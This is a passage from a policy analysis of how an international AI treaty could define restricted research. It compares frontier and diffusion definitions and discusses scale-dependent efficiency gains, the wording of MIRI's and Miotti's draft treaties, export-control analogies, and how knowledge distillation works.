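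They also trained small language models at two sizes, with and without selected techniques. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent techniques they tested made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. This fits the classification, but it means the evidence for very large gains at large scale comes from the literature, not these experiments. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the work, acknowledges in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the test model had only about 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and that the team held data fixed and left out post-training.

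The measured benefit of FlashAttention, one of the three compute-independent techniques, depends on how compute is measured. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. It therefore helps a developer limited by money or chips, but not one limited only by a cap on FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues measured more directly how gains change with scale. They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer to see how much more computation it needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design called the LSTM, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. A regulator who multiplied the claimed benefits of many small methods would overestimate their joint effect.

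They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, implies that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer makes training 352 times as efficient. Balancing model size and data better adds a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale add a factor of 2.6. Allowing for rounding, these multiply to a gain of 3,360, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

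For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been around 20-fold, which is less than hardware improves in a decade. Progress at that scale would be roughly 1.3-fold a year. If these extrapolations are right, the same discoveries helped developers with large compute budgets far more than those with small ones.

Patel and Han suggest a similar division between kinds of research. In their view, better model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs workable, because they prevented problems such as unstable training and lack of memory. Careful data selection may matter more to small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor material. If so, design research would tend to raise the frontier and data research would tend to widen access. They tested only small models, so the claim that data selection matters less to larger ones is a conjecture.

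A compute cap wouldn't necessarily block scale-dependent gains. The 2023 compute budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation is about a hundredth of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow, so the 352-fold gain would have been legal under that cap.

#### What this means for testing a method

A small experiment can miss a method's most important effect. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not much of a constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm with a twofold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold gain at 10^25. A regulator would need results from runs at many scales to recognise such an algorithm, and the treaty might prohibit the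 largest of those runs.

Researchers can extrapolate to some extent from smaller runs to larger ones. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. If so, a regulator could learn a good deal from medium-sized runs, but so could a developer trying to find prohibited methods.

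The result also depends on what a method is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A legal threshold such as "a gain of more than 20%" would mean little unless the treaty also named the reference method and the size of the run.

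Under a cap, the relevant comparison keeps the size of the run fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how comparing runs of different sizes can overestimate the gain. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The newer model would have needed 10^26 with the 2025 methods, so the gain looks about threefold. But if the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, it gets a model that would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 with the 2025 methods, so the gain at a fixed budget is only 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the overestimate is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. It can be very large over a decade of rapidly growing budgets, as in the work of Gundlach and colleagues.

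### How fast efficiency is rising

The threefold annual rate used above is an older estimate from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analyzed 231 language models covering 2012 to 2023. The analysis assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which one of its authors now calls clearly false. With updated data, the estimate's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

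| Source | What it estimates | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | Computation for a given prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gain over LSTMs at the budgets of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Models and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
| MIRI | Least computation needed to match a capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
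| Epoch AI, current best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (80% interval: 2× to 50×) |

The rate for Patel and Han assumes that their twelvefold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from models multiply over six years. This is reasonable because they found the two gains were mostly independent.

MIRI's figures are the closest to an estimate of the access effect. The analysis fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far. The median slope implies that the computation needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Epoch AI gives an example of how fragile such lines can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used around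 a fifth of the computation. Taken literally, that implies a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

These estimates seem to contradict the finding that small developers gain less than large ones. The results differ partly because MIRI includes post-training and better data, while Gundlach and colleagues leave out post-training and did not test data. They also cover different compute budgets, since a model that matches last year's leader with less compute may still use far more than 10^16 FLOP. The available figures don't show whether the compute needed to catch up falls faster than the frontier rises.

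Estimates can mislead even when they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all imply costs halve every six to eight months. One of them is for the cost of running models, and the essay attributes most of that decline to distilling ever better frontier models into smaller ones. A drafter who used this figure to predict the frontier would count an access effect as a performance effect.

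The newest evidence is the recent steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before post-training begins. Pachocki published the figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, estimate that the logarithmic measure of error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. Converting either rate into an annual efficiency gain requires knowing how much computation each model used.

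The steep decline may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

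If scale-dependent methods drive progress, a cap should slow it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that possibility but notes that METR examined Anthropic's research and reported no foreseeable bottlenecks. Anthropic's training budgets were not frozen, however, so METR's report is only indirect evidence of what would happen under a treaty.

#### Choosing a measure of the frontier

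Pretraining loss is convenient because it changes smoothly and doesn't reach a maximum score as many benchmarks do, but used alone it would miss a lot of research that raises the frontier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

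Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A drafter who tested research only by its effect on loss would create the same incentive. The test for whether research raises the frontier therefore needs to measure the finished model's capability, even though that measure is noisier.

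### Whether cheap models catch up anyway

The distinction between the frontier and access would matter less if low-budget models eventually became almost as good as the best ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that they will (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI*, 2026). It compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget, train on the same kind of data and benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms.

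The result follows from diminishing returns. In a standard scaling law, prediction error falls with effective compute roughly as

error = E + k × (A × C)^−α

where E is a minimum that no amount of computation can remove, and k and α are constants. The leader's growing budget C first opens up a gap. But as A rises for everyone, both developers approach E, and the gap has to close.

Suppose α is 0.1, close to the value Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, and suppose algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. By a rough calculation, the gap then peaks after about five years and shrinks to about a quarter of that peak by year 20. Under a compute cap, the leader's budget would stop growing, so the gap would start to shrink as soon as the leader reached the cap.

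The assumption that everyone gets the same efficiency gains is hard to reconcile with the evidence on scale, some of it from the same researchers. If large runs benefit more from new methods, A is smaller for the meek developer, and the gap may close much later. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the model holds for systems trained on synthetic data, which may learn skills that no human has. They also make an exception for direct competition, such as games, where a small difference in performance can decide who wins.

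A small gap in prediction error may also correspond to a large gap in capability, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. The benchmark evidence for convergence, by contrast, can overstate it. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, cannot exceed 100%, so weaker models catch up on the test even if the best models are still improving in other ways.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that governments should use the time while large companies are still ahead, and may later have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as chips. For a treaty, their argument is most persuasive when applied to a fixed, fairly modest level of capability, which cheaper hardware and published methods could bring within almost anyone's reach. It gives much less reason to expect a developer with $1,000 to match the world's best system.

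## How existing treaty drafts word the definition

A treaty has to define restricted research in words that researchers and inspectors can apply before anyone has measured what a method does. Few published texts attempt such a definition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites several proposals for limiting AI development, two of which include complete articles: a compute-cap treaty from 2023 and MIRI's draft agreement. An earlier version of MIRI's draft has a much broader definition.

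### A definition that no article uses

Andrea Miotti worked on the compute-cap treaty with Akash Wasil and published it as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above a compute threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they needed. Article I defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that leads to either

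- (a) a reduction in the computation, data, time or cost required to develop advanced AI systems, or
- (b) an improvement in AI capabilities.

Part (a) describes the access effect and part (b) resembles the performance effect, but neither is precise enough for a diffusion or frontier definition. The treaty does not define "advanced" AI systems, so part (a) sets no level L at which lower costs start to matter. Part (b) does not specify which systems' capabilities must improve, so a technique that made a poor translation program slightly better would qualify even if much better programs already existed. Since either result is enough, the definition covers almost any successful research on AI methods.

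This breadth does no harm, because no later article uses the term. Article III deals with better methods by adjusting the cap. It says that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, because of algorithmic progress and discoveries such as new prompting techniques, and it requires states to review the cap at least once a year. Research stays legal, so the treaty depends on states lowering the cap fast enough. A drafter who wanted to restrict research instead could not simply ban algorithmic improvement, because that would outlaw most of the field, including work on small, harmless models.

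A new distillation technique that made capable models cheaper to develop would count as an algorithmic improvement and have no legal consequence. The ban on possession and use would affect distillation much more. Nobody could lawfully keep a teacher model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so developers could distill only from models within the cap. MIRI's agreement is more lenient. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that companies could keep serving their existing models. Powerful teacher models would therefore remain available, and restricting distillation would require some other measure.

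### Two versions of MIRI's Article VIII

The older MIRI text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for an international ban on superintelligence. The draft is undated, but one of its notes gives a figure as of June 2025. Scher and colleagues revised it for their November 2025 report. The revised wording is still current, as MIRI repeated it in a May 2026 summary and Scher and colleagues republished the report in conference proceedings that July.

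Article VIII defines restricted research in both versions of the treaty, but the definitions differ a good deal. The treaty's technical staff would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that nobody may do.

| | Website draft | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent research that "advances the frontier of AI capabilities" or undermines the parties' ability to carry out the treaty | To restrict "only" research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
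| Training methods | Improvements that would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" | Improvements that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed |
| Training outside large data centres | Distributed methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Distributed methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods optimised to evade the compute limits |
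| AI that does not use machine learning | All research | Research that would serve either of the prohibited ends |
| AI chips | Better designs and better fabrication | The same |
| Applications such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in Article VIII | Permitted and encouraged, if general abilities do not advance |

*Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website restricts much more research than its stated frontier aim requires. It applies to research that meets "any of the conditions below", so meeting one condition is enough. An engineer who found a way to make an existing chatbot cheaper to run could show that the world's best model had not improved, and the research might still meet a condition. Under the general law of treaties, a court would interpret the conditions in the light of the treaty's purpose, which might help the engineer. But the words "deployment, or use" are hard to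 interpret narrowly. They work as a diffusion definition with no stated capability level, so they cover cheaper access even to capabilities that nobody is worried about.

The November report makes the purpose part of the test. Its agreement "restricts only" research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and then lists examples. Under this wording, the chatbot engineer would have a much better defence. Apart from the words about verification, this is close to a frontier definition, although it is based on progress towards a future danger rather than on a comparison with today's best system.

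#### How much improvement is too much

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" narrow the report's definition, but the draft doesn't quantify either one. If "dramatically" covered only savings as large as the transformer's, estimated at 7.2-fold, most research would remain legal.

But small improvements add up. Ten methods that each cut the necessary computation by a fifth would together cut it about ninefold if their savings multiplied fully, though none would look dramatic on its own. Scher and colleagues give this steady accumulation as a main reason for restricting research, so the adjectives in their article may exempt much of what worries them. In their commentary on the article, they go further than its text and call for prohibiting all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. They also wrote, when announcing the report, that the agreement "effectively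 halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", but a judge relying only on Article VIII would not find the word "all" there.

The website's draft avoids this gap by requiring only that a method "would improve" capability or efficiency, but this wording also covers a great deal of ordinary engineering.

Both versions depend on what a method *would* do, which researchers often do not know until they have tried it. This is a problem if a wrong guess is a crime. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison, and speculatively estimates that a ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A vague offence might be hard to prosecute, and it might also deter more work than the drafters intended, because cautious researchers would avoid work near the boundary.

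Finke describes a similar difficulty with the conditions for relaxing a treaty. A condition that accurately reflects the level of risk tends to be hard to verify, and companies with money at stake will try to meet its wording regardless of its intent. "Dramatically reduce" is close to what the drafters care about, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a discovery meets it. A fixed figure, such as a twofold saving, would be easier to check but also easier to get around, for example by splitting one discovery into several smaller ones.

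### Distillation under each wording

Neither version of Article VIII names distillation, but the website's version seems to cover it. A small student model that answers almost as well as its large teacher takes less compute to run, which is an improvement in the efficiency of AI use.

The wording fits distillation better than it fits most other ways of making AI cheaper to run. Article VIII restricts improvements to "methods used to create frontier models", which Article II limits to methods that change a model's parameters. A faster way of running an unchanged model would fall outside that definition. Distillation produces new parameters, often to make a model cheaper to use.

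A company could still object that the clause restricts only improvements to methods. If it distils a model using a well-known method, it has arguably improved a product without improving any method. On that interpretation, the treaty would stop researchers from finding better ways to distil but leave existing ways legal. This would slow the growth of an access effect without reducing the current effect.

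The November report is more ambiguous. Its capability wording covers training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". If "model" means the student, distillation can qualify, since it may turn a weak model into a much stronger one. If the phrase refers to the most capable models, distillation normally does not qualify, because the student ends up no more capable than its teacher. The reference to superintelligent performance makes the second reading more natural.

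The report's clause on compute covers methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". "Such systems" might mean general-purpose AI systems, which developers can build with much less compute by using distillation. It might instead mean systems with superintelligent performance, in which case distillation is irrelevant for now because nobody has a superintelligent model to distill.

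Treaty drafters also have to decide whose computation counts. Suppose a teacher model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a rival uses its answers to train a student model with 10^23 FLOP instead of the 5 × 10^23 that the same quality would otherwise require. The rival's own computation has fallen fivefold. But if an inspector includes the teacher's training, the student took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times what training it directly would have required. A diffusion definition should count only the computation the rival has to do, because that determines whether the rival can reach the level. The report's draft does not specify either method of counting.

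The exemption for applications would protect some distillation. A company that distils a large model into a program that only sorts customers' complaints could argue that it has not advanced general abilities. A company that distils a general assistant could not rely on the exemption, though it could still argue that the smaller model brings nobody closer to superintelligence. States could therefore cite this text either to permit distillation or to ban it.

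### What turns on "data generation"

Article II of the November report lists the "methods used to create frontier models", which include model designs, training algorithms, data curation and data generation. The inclusion of data generation could settle part of the argument about distillation, because a teacher model's answers are generated data.

The report's Article VIII does not use the phrase that Article II defines. The website's Article VIII restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models, as defined in Article II", so it plainly covers data generation, but the report's version refers to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A state could argue that the drafters changed the words because they meant something narrower. Another state could answer that Article II shows what the drafters considered a training method.

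A laboratory might discover how to choose the questions it puts to a teacher model so that student models learn twice as fast from the answers. If data generation counts as a training method, Article VIII covers the discovery once its effect is large enough. Otherwise, the laboratory can say that it used a lawful model to produce a dataset and then trained a student model in the ordinary way. This classification matters well beyond distillation, since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more to efficiency than better model recipes, at least in small models.

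Other evidence suggests that MIRI's researchers want to include data. Scher argues that a durable halt must address data as well as computing power and algorithms. Scher also lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, including reviewing training data for "prohibited data improvements". But Scher deliberately leaves open in that paper which research a treaty should restrict, so it does not settle what Article VIII means. A drafter could remove the doubt by using the defined phrase in both articles.

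Even then, a clause about methods might not cover the data itself. Someone could use a familiar technique to collect a million answers from a teacher model and publish them, which would help many developers without any new research. Article VIII forbids states to "share" prohibited research, but that would not obviously apply to a dataset from permitted work.

The November report also introduced a list of approved techniques, absent from the website's draft, that could affect distillation more directly. Any training run large enough to require monitoring may use only techniques on the list, so a large distillation run would be illegal unless the list included distillation, regardless of how Article VIII is interpreted. The rule would not apply to smaller runs. MIRI narrowed its definition of restricted research but tightened control over the techniques developers may use in larger training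 runs.

### A limit on diffusion that protects a limit on the frontier

Both MIRI drafts restrict research that would make the treaty hard to enforce. The clearest example is research on distributed training, in which groups of chips in different places work together on one model. Distributed training increases the number of actors who could train a model without inspectors noticing. It need not raise the best achievable capability. A single data centre with the same chips could train the model at least as well, because its chips exchange data faster.

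Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most that the agreement allows outside monitored facilities, would take about two years to reach the limit on training computation. Linking 100 clusters of this size, each of which would look legal on its own, would cut that time to about a week if no efficiency were lost.

The clause on distributed training is meant to prevent any actor from reaching superintelligence without detection. It works like a diffusion clause, by limiting how many actors can do something, but its purpose is to limit the best achievable capability. It does not cover people who gain access to weaker models.

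The website's version restricts any training method optimised for "widely available or consumer hardware", whatever level of capability it would enable. That would include a technique that helped a student train a small language model on a gaming computer. The November report restricts distributed methods only if they would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. That change removes most of the restriction on harmless access but keeps the part that protects inspections.

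The report also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits. This wording depends on a method's purpose, whereas the rest of the clause depends on its effect. A developer who was trying to save money and found a method ideal for evasion could deny having optimised it for that purpose. Judging methods by their effect is safer for the treaty, but harsher on someone who discovers one by accident.

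Distillation could also come under the verification provision, because the report's opening sentence covers research that would undermine verification in general, with distributed training as only one example. If distillation allowed a small hidden cluster to produce a model close to the frontier, a state could argue that it undermined verification even though it had not raised the frontier. The argument would depend on how capable the distilled model was and how easily inspectors could have found an ordinary training run. This argument would not cover a small company that openly distilled a weak model.

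Scher's list of verification measures confirms that a frontier treaty needs some control of diffusion, since it includes preventing the spread of algorithms, data, and AI systems that can do AI research. Scher notes that these measures would help governments trust that nobody was continuing the work in secret, though they are not traditional verification measures.

### Two older models of drafting

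#### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has an aim much like that of a frontier definition. According to its preamble, as published by Justice Canada, ending nuclear explosions will help disarmament by "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and by ending the development of advanced new types. "Qualitative improvement" means better weapons, rather than more weapons or more states that have them.

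States negotiated over the choice of verbs. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, proposed that the treaty "should end the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". The final text applies "ending" only to advanced new types and uses the weaker "constraining" for improvement in general.

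It matters more to a drafter that the negotiators put this aim in the preamble. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* that FAS hosts presents the paragraph as something the parties recognise, not as an obligation. The treaty's first article prohibits nuclear explosions, which instruments can detect, but not research on better weapons. A state may therefore keep improving its designs with computer simulations if it can do so without a nuclear explosion.

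Miotti's treaty has a similar structure. It defines algorithmic improvement but prohibits systems above a measurable amount of computation. The nearest research equivalent to a test ban would be a ban on large experiments, with a preamble explaining its purpose. Inspectors would then not have to predict what an idea might lead to.

A ban on large experiments would miss a lot of research. Scher reports an analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. The ban would still slow progress, because the other half needed more and many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale. It would work best against methods whose benefits appear only in big training runs.

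#### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls provide a model for a diffusion definition. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate controls on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its lists specify performance levels above which a product needs a licence. They also control "required" technology, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions.

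American export regulations illustrate the term "required" with an example. Suppose a product needs a licence if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Manufacturers can reach only 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, but they pass 400 when they add D and E. Only D and E are "required", so A, B and C remain uncontrolled, although nobody could make the product without them.

This test has two features that the AI drafts lack. It sets a level, so a government does not have to control every improvement to every product. It also separates the technology that takes a manufacturer past that level from the common knowledge that the technology builds on. A treaty based on this test could leave the transformer unrestricted and restrict only a method that took developers past a specified capability.

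With AI, however, it is often impossible to say which method is peculiarly responsible, because a developer who falls just short of level L can either adopt a better method or use more computation. But if a compute cap prevents developers from reaching L with known methods, and a new method would take them past L, then the new method is "required" in much the same sense as D and E. The Wassenaar test therefore suits a treaty with a compute cap better than one without.

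Distillation could meet the test. If a company could reach L only with a teacher model's answers, its technique for obtaining and using them would be responsible for the difference. This would hold even if another company had passed L years before, so the test is one of diffusion.

A drafter should not copy the Wassenaar rules in full. They exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, which makes sense when governments want to control sales without interfering with universities. But in AI, a published paper can raise the capability of every developer who reads it. MIRI's drafts do the opposite and forbid publishing or teaching prohibited research.

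### Two sample clauses

The clauses below are the author's illustrations for a treaty that already has a compute cap. They do not come from any existing draft.

> **Frontier clause (illustration).** "Restricted research" means research on a method for creating or modifying general-purpose AI systems if, within the training limits of this Treaty, the method alone or combined with other known methods is reasonably likely to produce a system that exceeds the reference level. The reference level is the highest level that any system had reached on the tests in Annex A when this Treaty entered into force.

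> **Diffusion clause (illustration).** "Restricted research" means research on a method for creating, copying or modifying AI systems if the method, alone or together with other methods developed after this Treaty entered into force, is reasonably likely to halve the computation or money that an actor needs to obtain a system at the level specified in Annex B. This amount does not include what others have spent on a system whose outputs or parameters the actor uses.

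The frontier clause fixes the reference level as of a set date because, if the level rose with every new system, each violation would make the next advance legal. The clause depends on tests, so it could miss a system that became more dangerous in ways the tests did not measure. It also permits research that moves developers under the cap closer to the reference level but not past it, so the parties might want to set the level somewhat lower for safety.

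The diffusion clause adds savings together so that a series of small improvements can't escape restriction one by one. This is harsh because once new methods have halved the cost, the clause restricts any further saving at that level, however small. The parties could soften the rule by allowing a fixed amount of progress each year.

The last sentence of the diffusion clause settles whose computation counts. A company that trains its model on answers from a rival's model must count the price of the answers and the cost of training its own model, but not the cost of training the rival's. Research on this kind of training, called distillation, therefore falls within the clause whenever it would halve the cost of reaching the specified level. Under the frontier clause, the same research is legal unless it is likely to help produce a system above the reference level.

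## Distillation under a frontier definition

A frontier clause need not restrict research on compressing a finished model into a smaller one, because a student that copies its teacher should not end up better than the teacher. This reasoning fails for some newer forms of distillation, which several developers now use to train their best models.

### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In ordinary training, it learns only from the token that actually came next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave a small model more to learn from, namely the probabilities that a large, trained model assigns to all the options. They called these probabilities soft targets. Rich Caruana and others had already compressed groups of models in a similar way. Hinton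 and colleagues added a temperature, T, which controls how evenly the probability is spread:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's raw score for option i, and q_i is the resulting probability. Models normally run at a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the teacher's scores are 8 for "cup", 4 for "glass" and 0 for "cloud".

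| Next word | Ordinary target | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 100% | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| glass | 0% | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| cloud | 0% | 0.03% | 9.0% |

Only the soft targets contain the information that "glass" is a worse guess than "cup" but a much better one than "cloud". Suppose two students both give "cup" 90%, but one gives "glass" 9% and "cloud" 1%, while the other gives "glass" 1% and "cloud" 9%. Ordinary training penalises them equally, by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Against the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the penalty is 0.148 for the student that gives "glass" 9% and 0.187 for the one that gives "cloud" 9%. When T = 4 is applied to the teacher and both students, the penalties are 0.88 and 0.96, so the difference roughly doubles.

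The full training objective combines both kinds of target:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(correct word, student) + λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

H is the penalty just calculated, called cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which weakens the training signal from the soft targets by about the same factor.

In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when also trained to match a larger network's soft targets. The larger network made 67. Soft targets also reduce the amount of training data needed. With 3% of the training examples, a speech model classified 44.5% of sound frames correctly after ordinary training and 57.0% with soft targets. A model trained on all the examples classified 58.9% correctly.

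Many developers now train the student only on text that the teacher wrote, without the teacher's probabilities. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) calls this use of distillation common. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanation and replication by the AI company Thinking Machines, the weakness of this approach is that the student sees only the situations a good teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained on, and its errors compound.

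On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own answers. The teacher then reads each answer and calculates how probable it would have found every token. The penalty for a token is

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. If both gave it 50%, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own answers is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, but it usually gives one score for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

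On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning or further training on teacher text. Thinking Machines cites results for Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from Alibaba. A small model that had trained on teacher text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines raised a model's score from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation than further training on teacher text would have needed, though the figure for teacher text was extrapolated.

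On-policy distillation is much worse at passing on facts than skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested four models on synthetic tasks. The students' success rate rose from near zero to above 95% when the teacher had a new skill, but stayed at or below about 30% when the teacher had facts that the students had never seen, because the students could not distinguish the right answer from other plausible ones.

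### Why distillation looks harmless

Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. Because the larger model already exists, a smaller one that is no more capable does not advance the frontier.

A strong teacher does not guarantee a strong student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher can offer something the student did not meet in its earlier training, which takes more than a higher test score. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) first used a 30-billion-parameter mathematics teacher derived from the student itself. When they replaced it with a 235-billion-parameter model that was much better at mathematics, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 65% to 52%. With a different form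 of the training objective, it fell to less than 1%.

The best quantitative evidence that distillation is harmless under a frontier definition comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Apple. They trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size of both models and the amount of data each received, then fitted a formula for the student's prediction error that matched the results to within about 1%. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best.

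Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's prediction error. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then made it worse. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, where a very capable teacher is too hard for the student to imitate.

Whether distillation beat ordinary training depended on who paid for the teacher.

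| Situation | Better choice for a student of a given size |
|---|---|
| A suitable teacher exists, and the student's training budget is modest | Distillation |
| A suitable teacher exists, and the student's training budget is very large | Ordinary training |
| The developer must train a teacher and wants only one student | Ordinary training |
| The developer must train a teacher but will use it for many students, or sell access to it | Distillation, up to a certain budget |

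The compute budget at which ordinary training catches up with distillation grows with the size of the student. The teacher's compute matters so much because it can far exceed the student's, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. A student with 3 billion parameters needs 9 × 10^21 operations to train on 500 billion tokens. A teacher with 30 billion parameters needs 3 × 10^22 operations to process the same tokens, and 1.1 × 10^23 for its own training on 600 billion tokens. The student's training is only about 6% of the total.

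A developer trying to pass the frontier has no stronger teacher available, so it has to use computation to train one. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always produced the better model in that situation. They say this is unsurprising, since otherwise an indirect method would beat minimising the error directly with the same computation. Distillation from a single teacher therefore seems a poor way to raise the frontier in the first large training run.

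The argument does not carry over easily to post-training. The study measured errors in predicting text, not success at tasks, and it did not cover reinforcement learning. Its models were small by current standards. Even so, some students predicted text better than their teachers, so a drafter cannot assume that a student will never outperform its teacher.

### Merging specialists into one model

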